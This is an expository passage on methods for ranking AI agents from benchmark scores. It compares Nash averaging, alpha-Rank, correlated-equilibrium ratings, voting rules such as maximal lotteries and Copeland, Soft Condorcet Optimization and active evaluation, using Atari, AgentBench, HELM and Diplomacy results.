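In the agent-versus-task game, the only conversions that never change the equilibrium are multiplying the whole table by one positive number and adding one constant to every cell. If every task measures distance, an evaluator can convert the whole table from metres to feet, but converting a single column can change the equilibrium.

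At large $\alpha$, alpha-Rank allows a somewhat wider range of rescalings because only the direction of each arrow matters. Any increasing function leaves the ranking unchanged if the evaluator applies it to every score in the table. For example, squaring all the scores in the divided version changes no arrow. But using a separate function for each task can reverse the task player's arrows, as min-max scaling did for C.

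### Ratings based on correlated equilibria

Because the agent-versus-task game is zero-sum, every exact CE or CCE has the same marginals as a Nash equilibrium. In the divided version, only agents A and B have positive probability, and their ratings under an exact CE or the maximum-entropy CCE are again 0.582. With raw scores, every exact CE and CCE always pairs A with T1. Using a correlated equilibrium therefore does not remove the need to put the tasks' scores on a common scale.

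The exact equilibrium in the divided version gives C zero probability, so C's payoff rating has to come from approximate equilibria. As the tolerance approaches zero, the maximum-entropy distribution pairs C with T1 and T2 in the same proportions as the other agents, so C's rating approaches its Nash average of 0.555.

With raw scores, A's rating approaches 0.9 in this limit, but B's approaches 800, which puts B first even though the equilibrium never uses it. To see why, suppose both players have a tiny tolerance $\epsilon$. The task player scores 799.6 less when B is paired with T2 than with T1, so the distribution can give the T2 pair a probability of only about $\epsilon/800$. The agent player gets 800 from that pair, whereas A would have scored 200. This surplus offsets the small loss from using C instead of A on T1, so the distribution can include C on T1 more often. Spreading the probability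 this way raises the entropy, so the selection rule favours it. Nearly all of B's tiny probability ends up on T2, so its rating approaches its score there.

The deviation ratings of Marris and colleagues avoid this result by comparing all agents against the same task choices. On raw scores, the ratings are 0 for A, −0.3 for C and −0.5 for B, but these still depend on T1 alone. In the divided version, the ratings are 0 for A and B and −0.027 for C, so the choice of scale again determines whether A wins outright or ties with B.

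### Keeping only the order

An evaluator can remove the units by keeping only the order of the agents on each task. The order is A, C, B on T1 and B, C, A on T2, whatever units the scores use. Lanctot and colleagues take this approach in their 2023 work on voting, which treats each task as a voter.

With only these two opposite orders, any rule that treats all tasks equally and all agents equally must tie A and B. C ties with them if the rule compares agents in pairs, because each agent in a pair wins one task, but comes last if the rule counts only first places. Copying T1 breaks the tie because the copy counts as another vote. A then beats both B and C by two tasks to one, and C beats B by the same margin.

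## The same Atari scores ranked by Nash averaging, alpha-Rank and voting

In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging, alpha-Rank and nine voting rules to the scores of eight agents on 54 Atari games. Hessel and colleagues had published these scores in their 2017 paper on Rainbow. Seven of the agents are DQN and its descendants. The eighth, A3C, learns by adjusting its policy directly.

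### Nash averaging on four games

The task player would always pick Skiing on the raw scores, so Lanctot and colleagues followed Balduzzi and colleagues in rescaling each game's scores from 0 to 1. They then ran Nash averaging on the eight agents, and again after adding a human and a player that acts at random.

| | Eight agents | With the human and the random player |
|---|---|---|
| Tied for first | Rainbow, distributional DQN, A3C, dueling network | Rainbow, distributional DQN, A3C, human |
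| Nash average of the tied agents | 0.389 | 0.425 |
| Games with positive weight | Assault 0.36, Boxing 0.29, Breakout 0.26, Venture 0.09 | Montezuma's Revenge 0.40, Breakout 0.39, Gopher 0.17, Asterix 0.03 |

The task player used four games each time, and only Breakout appears in both lists. Lanctot and colleagues call this reliance on a few difficult games adversarial task selection.

The dueling network dropped out of the tie although its raw scores hadn't changed. The two new players give the agent player more options and stretch the scale of any game on which the human is the best or the random player is the worst. Lanctot and colleagues didn't test these effects separately, so we can't tell which of them removed the dueling network.

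### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose voting as an alternative. They treat each task as a voter whose ballot ranks the agents from highest score to lowest, and a voting rule combines the ballots into one ranking. This procedure never compares scores across tasks, so Skiing needs no special treatment.

They illustrate it with three agents who compete in five sports. The ballots are as follows.

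| Number of sports | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 1 | B | C | A |

C finishes ahead of A in three of the five sports, and ahead of B in three. A Condorcet winner is an agent that wins more tasks than it loses against each other agent. Not every set of ballots has one, because the majorities can form a cycle.

Some voting rules don't guarantee first place to a Condorcet winner. Plurality counts first places, and here A and C tie with two each. The Borda count gives an agent one point for every agent ranked below it on each ballot. A and C tie again with 6 points each, and B gets 3. Elo also ties A and C, because each wins six of its ten comparisons.

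Copeland's rule gives each agent one point for every other agent it beats head to head and half a point for each tie. It ranks C first, A second and B third. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs of agents, gives the same order.

On the Atari scores, Rainbow was the Condorcet winner, and all nine rules put it first.

| Agent | Nash averaging | Alpha-Rank | Borda count | Games in which it came first |
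|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | tied for first | 1st | 1st (295 points) | 19 |
| Distributional DQN | tied for first | 2nd | 2nd (247) | 8 |
| Prioritised replay | below the tie | 4th | 3rd (222) | 6 |
| Dueling network | tied for first | 3rd | 4th (201) | 5 |
| A3C | tied for first | 5th | 5th (187) | 12 |
| Double DQN | below the tie | 6th | 6th (159) | 2 |
| Noisy DQN | below the tie | 7th | 7th (122) | 2 |
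| DQN | below the tie | 8th | 8th (79) | 0 |

A3C's place varied more than any other agent's across the voting rules. It came second under plurality because it had the best score in 12 games, but it came fourth or fifth under most other rules. Hessel and colleagues had also published scores for a second way of starting the games, and those scores produced the same nine rankings.

The eight agents ranked in a different order in each of the 54 games, which surprised Lanctot and colleagues because most of the agents are closely related. There are 40,320 possible orders, so 54 orders drawn at random would include a repeat only about 3.5 per cent of the time. The lack of repeats is therefore weak evidence that the games test different abilities.

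After Lanctot and colleagues added the human and the random player, Rainbow was still the Condorcet winner, and the original eight agents kept almost the same order. The human had the best score in 19 games and so came first under plurality, but came sixth under the Borda count and seventh under the five rules that always elect a Condorcet winner. So voting avoids one kind of instability, but the evaluator still has to decide whether an agent that is best at a third of the games and mediocre at many others deserves a high rank.

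### Why alpha-Rank came close to the vote

Alpha-Rank gave some mass to every agent and every game. With a high ranking intensity, each agent's mass was between 0.07 and 0.21, and each game's was between 0.005 and 0.057. Equal shares would be 0.125 per agent and about 0.019 per game, so even the game with the least mass had about a quarter of an equal share. Alpha-Rank ranked the agents in the same order as the Borda count, except that the dueling network and prioritised replay swapped places.

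Lanctot and colleagues observe that alpha-Rank is much less adversarial here than Nash averaging, but they don't explain why. The response graph suggests an explanation, but nobody has tested this inference on these data.

In a Nash equilibrium, the task player uses only the games on which the mix of agents does worst. In alpha-Rank with a high $\alpha$, a game can gain mass if it is harder for the current agent than the game it replaces, even if other games are harder still.

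Scaling each game's scores from 0 to 1 also lets the walk reach every game, because the worst agent on a game scores 0 there. When that agent is in play on a game where it scores more than 0, the task player gains by switching to the game where it scores 0. The agent player then gains by switching to any better agent, so the walk can reach the game's whole column.

The resemblance to voting would come from the agent player's switches. Whether Rainbow can replace DQN on a given game depends only on which scores higher, which is also all that a ballot records. An agent that beats most others on most games, as Rainbow does, will replace them often and rarely be replaced. The games still don't count equally, as they would in a vote, because the task player's switches depend on the common scale.

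Lanctot and colleagues don't say which scale they used for alpha-Rank. It can't have been the raw scores, because the walk would then have settled on Skiing and the best agent at it, leaving almost no mass on any other agent or game. They report only one setting. They didn't try a second scale, add the human and the random player, or copy a game, though each kind of change reversed alpha-Rank's order in the worked example with three agents and two tasks. So although alpha-Rank agrees with voting on this table, it may not on others.

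### Maximal lotteries

One of the nine voting rules, the maximal lottery, is closely related to Nash averaging. Let $N(x,y)$ be the number of tasks on which agent $x$ scores higher than agent $y$. The margin between them is

$$M(x,y) = N(x,y) - N(y,x)$$

In the margin game, two players each pick an agent, and the first receives the margin of its agent over the other. A maximal lottery is a Nash equilibrium strategy of this zero-sum game. In other words, it is a probability distribution $p$ over agents for which

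$$p^\top M q \ge 0 \quad \text{for every distribution } q$$

No other mix of agents beats the maximal lottery on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery puts all the probability on that agent.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) attributes the idea to Germain Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn. Other researchers later rediscovered it under names such as the von Neumann winner. Marris and colleagues point out that Nash averaging solves the same kind of game but allows any zero-sum payoffs.

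The main difference is that the opponent chooses tasks in the agent-versus-task game, and can concentrate on a few of them, but chooses another agent in the margin game, where every task has already counted once in the margin. A maximal lottery also ranks agents by their probability in the solution, whereas Nash averaging ranks them by expected score.

A cycle among the weaker models in early Chatbot Arena data shows how the probabilities are calculated. RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B by 20 votes, ChatGLM beat GPT4All-13B-snoozy by 2, and GPT4All beat RWKV by 2. In a cycle of three, each agent's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so GPT4All gets 20/24, or 0.833, and the others get 2/24, or 0.083, each.

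GPT4All gets the highest probability because the only one of the three that beats it, ChatGLM, loses heavily to RWKV. But if just two of the people who preferred GPT4All to RWKV had voted the other way, RWKV would have beaten both of the others. Like Nash averaging, a maximal lottery can change abruptly after a tiny change in the data.

Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries because of three properties:

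- **Condorcet consistency:** an agent that beats every other agent head to head comes first.
- **Population consistency:** an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins on the combined set.
- **Clone consistency:** adding near-copies of an agent doesn't change whether the other agents win.

No rule that always names a winner without randomising can have both population consistency and Condorcet consistency. Plurality and the Borda count have only the first, and Copeland and Kemeny have only the second. A maximal lottery can have both because its result is a probability distribution.

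A maximal lottery identifies only the winners, so Lanctot and colleagues designed an iterative version. It removes the agents with positive probability and solves the margin game again for the rest, repeating until none remain. Agents removed in the same round form a level. On the eight Atari agents, A3C and the dueling network shared a level because each scored higher than the other in 27 games.

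### What each method ignores

The methods can treat a clear leader very differently, as they do on AgentBench, which tests language models as agents in eight environments. Lanctot and colleagues used its scores for 25 models. GPT-4 came first in seven of the environments, and all nine voting rules ranked it first.

Under Nash averaging, GPT-4 only tied for first with GPT-3.5-turbo, at 0.889. The task player put a weight of 0.865 on web shopping, the one environment where GPT-4 wasn't the best, and 0.135 on household tasks, so the other six environments had no effect. The reported weights imply that GPT-3.5-turbo's rescaled score on household tasks was only about 0.18, compared with 1 for GPT-4. The tie hides this gap, which would matter to most people choosing a model for general use.

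The methods disagreed even more sharply in a smaller test, in which Lanctot and colleagues compared seven prompts that told a language model how to summarise descriptions of invented tourist destinations. The prompt that asked for simple words was the Condorcet winner over five tasks, but Nash averaging, which used only two of the tasks, ranked it last. The scores were close and there were only five ballots, so this is poor evidence about the prompts themselves.

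Voting loses information too, because it ignores the size of each lead. Suppose that, on a common scale from 0 to 1, agent A scores 0.01 more than agent B on 28 games and 0.5 less on the other 26. Voting ranks A first by 28 games to 26, although B's mean is about 0.24 higher. That is a bad mistake if the scale is meaningful, but the 0.24 may not mean much if the scale is an arbitrary choice, as it is in the Atari data.

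Voting results also depend on the mix of tasks in the benchmark. On the Atari table, adding eight copies of one game that A3C wins would put A3C ahead of Rainbow under plurality, by 20 first places to 19. Clone consistency doesn't prevent this, because it covers only copies of agents. Nash averaging usually resists padding with copies or easy tasks.

Lanctot and colleagues accept this sensitivity because it lets evaluators decide which tasks matter. They demonstrate it on HELM, a collection of language-model tests, using 37 models and eight criteria. With equal votes, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won or tied every head-to-head comparison. When they counted toxicity five times and bias and fairness three times each, YaLM, a model from the Russian company Yandex, won under seven of the nine rules. An evaluator can state and defend such weights openly, but anyone who controls the list of tasks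 can change the ranking in the same way without disclosing it.

The case for adversarial weighting is therefore strongest when a suite has grown without a plan and contains many easy or repetitive tasks. But Nash averaging can put most of the weight on a single hard or badly scaled task, as it did with web shopping. Equal votes or stated weights are easier to justify when someone has chosen the tasks to represent the work agents will do.

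Gemp and colleagues combined the two approaches by choosing games adversarially but using grades instead of scores, and Rainbow was still the strongest agent. They point out that the 2023 voting result corresponds to weighting every game equally. Their own result suggests that Rainbow's tie with A3C and the others under Nash averaging depends on how large the leads were, not just on who was ahead in each game.

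### Thousands of players and incomplete data

Voting doesn't need a result for every combination of players, which matters in games with many participants. Lanctot and colleagues had records of 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game, among 52,958 people. A full payoff table with any of these people in each of the seven positions would need about $10^{33}$ combinations, far too many for Nash averaging, alpha-Rank or ratings based on correlated equilibria. Even the margin matrix would have 2.8 billion entries.

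Each recorded game can serve as a ballot that ranks its seven players. Lanctot and colleagues built rankings from 28,049 games and used them to predict the order of finish in the other 3,000, repeating this with 50 random splits. They measured error as the number of player pairs, out of 21 per game, that a ranking put in the wrong order. In this 2023 test, Copeland's rule had the lowest error, significantly lower than Elo's. The Borda count did significantly worse than Elo.

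Copeland's advantage disappeared in a later test in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024). This test required every player in the 3,000 test games to appear at least once in the other games. Copeland and Elo then both averaged 8.34 errors per game, while the paper's new method, Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO), got as low as 8.05.

SCO approximates the Kemeny rule, which is impractical for large numbers of agents because it has to search through all possible orders. With only 16 agents there are already about 21 trillion, as Li and colleagues note. SCO instead gives each agent $a$ a numerical rating $\theta_a$ and adjusts the ratings to minimise

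$$\sum_{a,b} N(a,b)\, \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\theta_a - \theta_b)/\tau}}$$

If most ballots put $a$ above $b$, the sum is smaller when $\theta_a > \theta_b$. When the temperature $\tau$ is small, each term is close to 0 for a ballot that agrees with the ratings and close to 1 for one that disagrees, so the sum approximates the number of disagreements. The sum changes smoothly with the ratings, unlike the exact count, so gradient descent can reduce it.

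Lanctot and colleagues prove that minimizing this sum gives a Condorcet winner the highest allowed rating. Elo has no such guarantee. Suppose two ballots rank the agents A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three ballots to two, so SCO puts it first. Elo rates A higher because A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins six.

The guarantee doesn't always hold in practice, because gradient descent can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. On 12,680 sets of ballots from elections, sports and other sources, SCO usually ranked the Condorcet winner first when there was one. It did so 92 to 100 per cent of the time in every size group up to 500 candidates, but only 56 per cent of the time when there were more than 500.

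The 8.05 errors in Diplomacy came from a variant that minimises a different function and lacks the guarantee. The version described above reached 8.10. Both gains are small, since 8.34 errors corresponds to predicting about 60 per cent of pairs correctly and 8.05 to about 62 per cent. The SCO figures are also slightly optimistic, because they are the lowest errors reached on the test games during training, and the errors rose again afterwards.

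SCO's advantage was clearest when many comparisons were missing. In simulated tournaments among 20 players, it recovered the true order more accurately than the other methods when at least 59 per cent of the pairs had never met.

### Ranking agents from few samples

Running every agent on every task many times can take a lot of computation, so an evaluator may want a good ranking before the table of scores is complete. In 2026, Lanctot and colleagues compared 17 methods for this problem, which they call active evaluation. In each round, a method selects one task and two agents, receives one noisy score for each agent, and outputs a ranking of all the agents.

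The main tests used simulated data with eight agents and 50 tasks. The researchers drew a true ranking at random, then gave each task its own ranking, which tended to resemble the true one. The probability of a task ranking was proportional to $\phi^d$, where $d$ is the number of pairs on which it disagrees with the true ranking. With $\phi = 0$, every task has the true ranking, and with $\phi = 1$, all rankings are equally likely. The agents' mean scores on each task ranged from 0 to 100, and individual scores varied around those means with a standard deviation of 20.

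The error measure combines two kinds of mistake. For an evaluator who cares about the best $k$ of $m$ agents, it is

$$\frac{m-k}{m-1}\, I + \frac{k-1}{m-1}\, K$$

Here $I$ is the share of the true top $k$ that the reported top $k$ leaves out, and $K$ is the share of pairs within the true top $k$ that the method puts in the wrong order. The error depends only on finding the best agent when $k = 1$, and only on the order when $k = m$. With eight agents and $k = 3$, $I$ has a weight of 5/7. Lanctot and colleagues averaged the error over 10,000 rounds, so methods that reach a good ranking early score better.

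The Atari test used the means and standard deviations that Badia and colleagues published with Agent57 for eight players on 57 games. It rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 100 and simulated noisy scores. The errors for $k = 3$ were as follows.

| Method | Simulated, $\phi = 0.3$ | Simulated, $\phi = 0.6$ | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
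| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

In the simulated data with $\phi = 0.3$, several methods ranked the top three agents in the right order within 2,000 rounds, an average of only ten scores per agent on each task. The plain mean did very well because all the simulated tasks used the same scale. On Atari it did badly, even after rescaling, while Elo and SCO remained accurate.

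Nash averaging did poorly on both kinds of data. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to adversarial task selection, in which the task player favours tasks on which the agents score low. Those tasks may order the agents very differently from the true ranking. The figures for simulated data come from a version that solves the game again as data accumulates. There is no published Atari result for that version, so the Atari figure comes from a second version that adjusts the players' strategies gradually.

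On simulated data, the gradual version did much better than the first version, which solves the game again. In the test with eight near-copies of agents, its error was 0.019, compared with 0.178 for the first version and 0.017 for Elo. So part of Nash averaging's large error on simulated data seems to come from how the first version handles incomplete data, rather than from the aim of testing agents on difficult tasks. But the gradual version still did poorly on Atari.

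The definition of a correct ranking also puts Nash averaging at a disadvantage. In the simulations, every task is a noisy version of one true order, so Nash averaging wastes information by concentrating on a few tasks. The simulations contain no groups of redundant tasks, which Nash averaging was designed to handle.

The Atari test had no independent true ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues measured error against the Kemeny ranking, the one that disagrees least with the 57 games. SCO is designed to approximate this ranking, so its low error shows that it finds the ranking quickly, but not that the ranking is right. Rankings based on the plain mean or Nash averaging could differ from it even with unlimited data.

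Neither alpha-Rank nor ratings based on correlated equilibria were among the 17 methods. In an agent-versus-task game, ratings from a maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium would use the same mix of tasks as Nash averaging, so they would probably have similar trouble with this test. Alpha-Rank's result is harder to predict. It spread its weight over all 54 games in the 2023 data, which should help, but alpha-Rank is sensitive to noisy scores when the ranking intensity is high.
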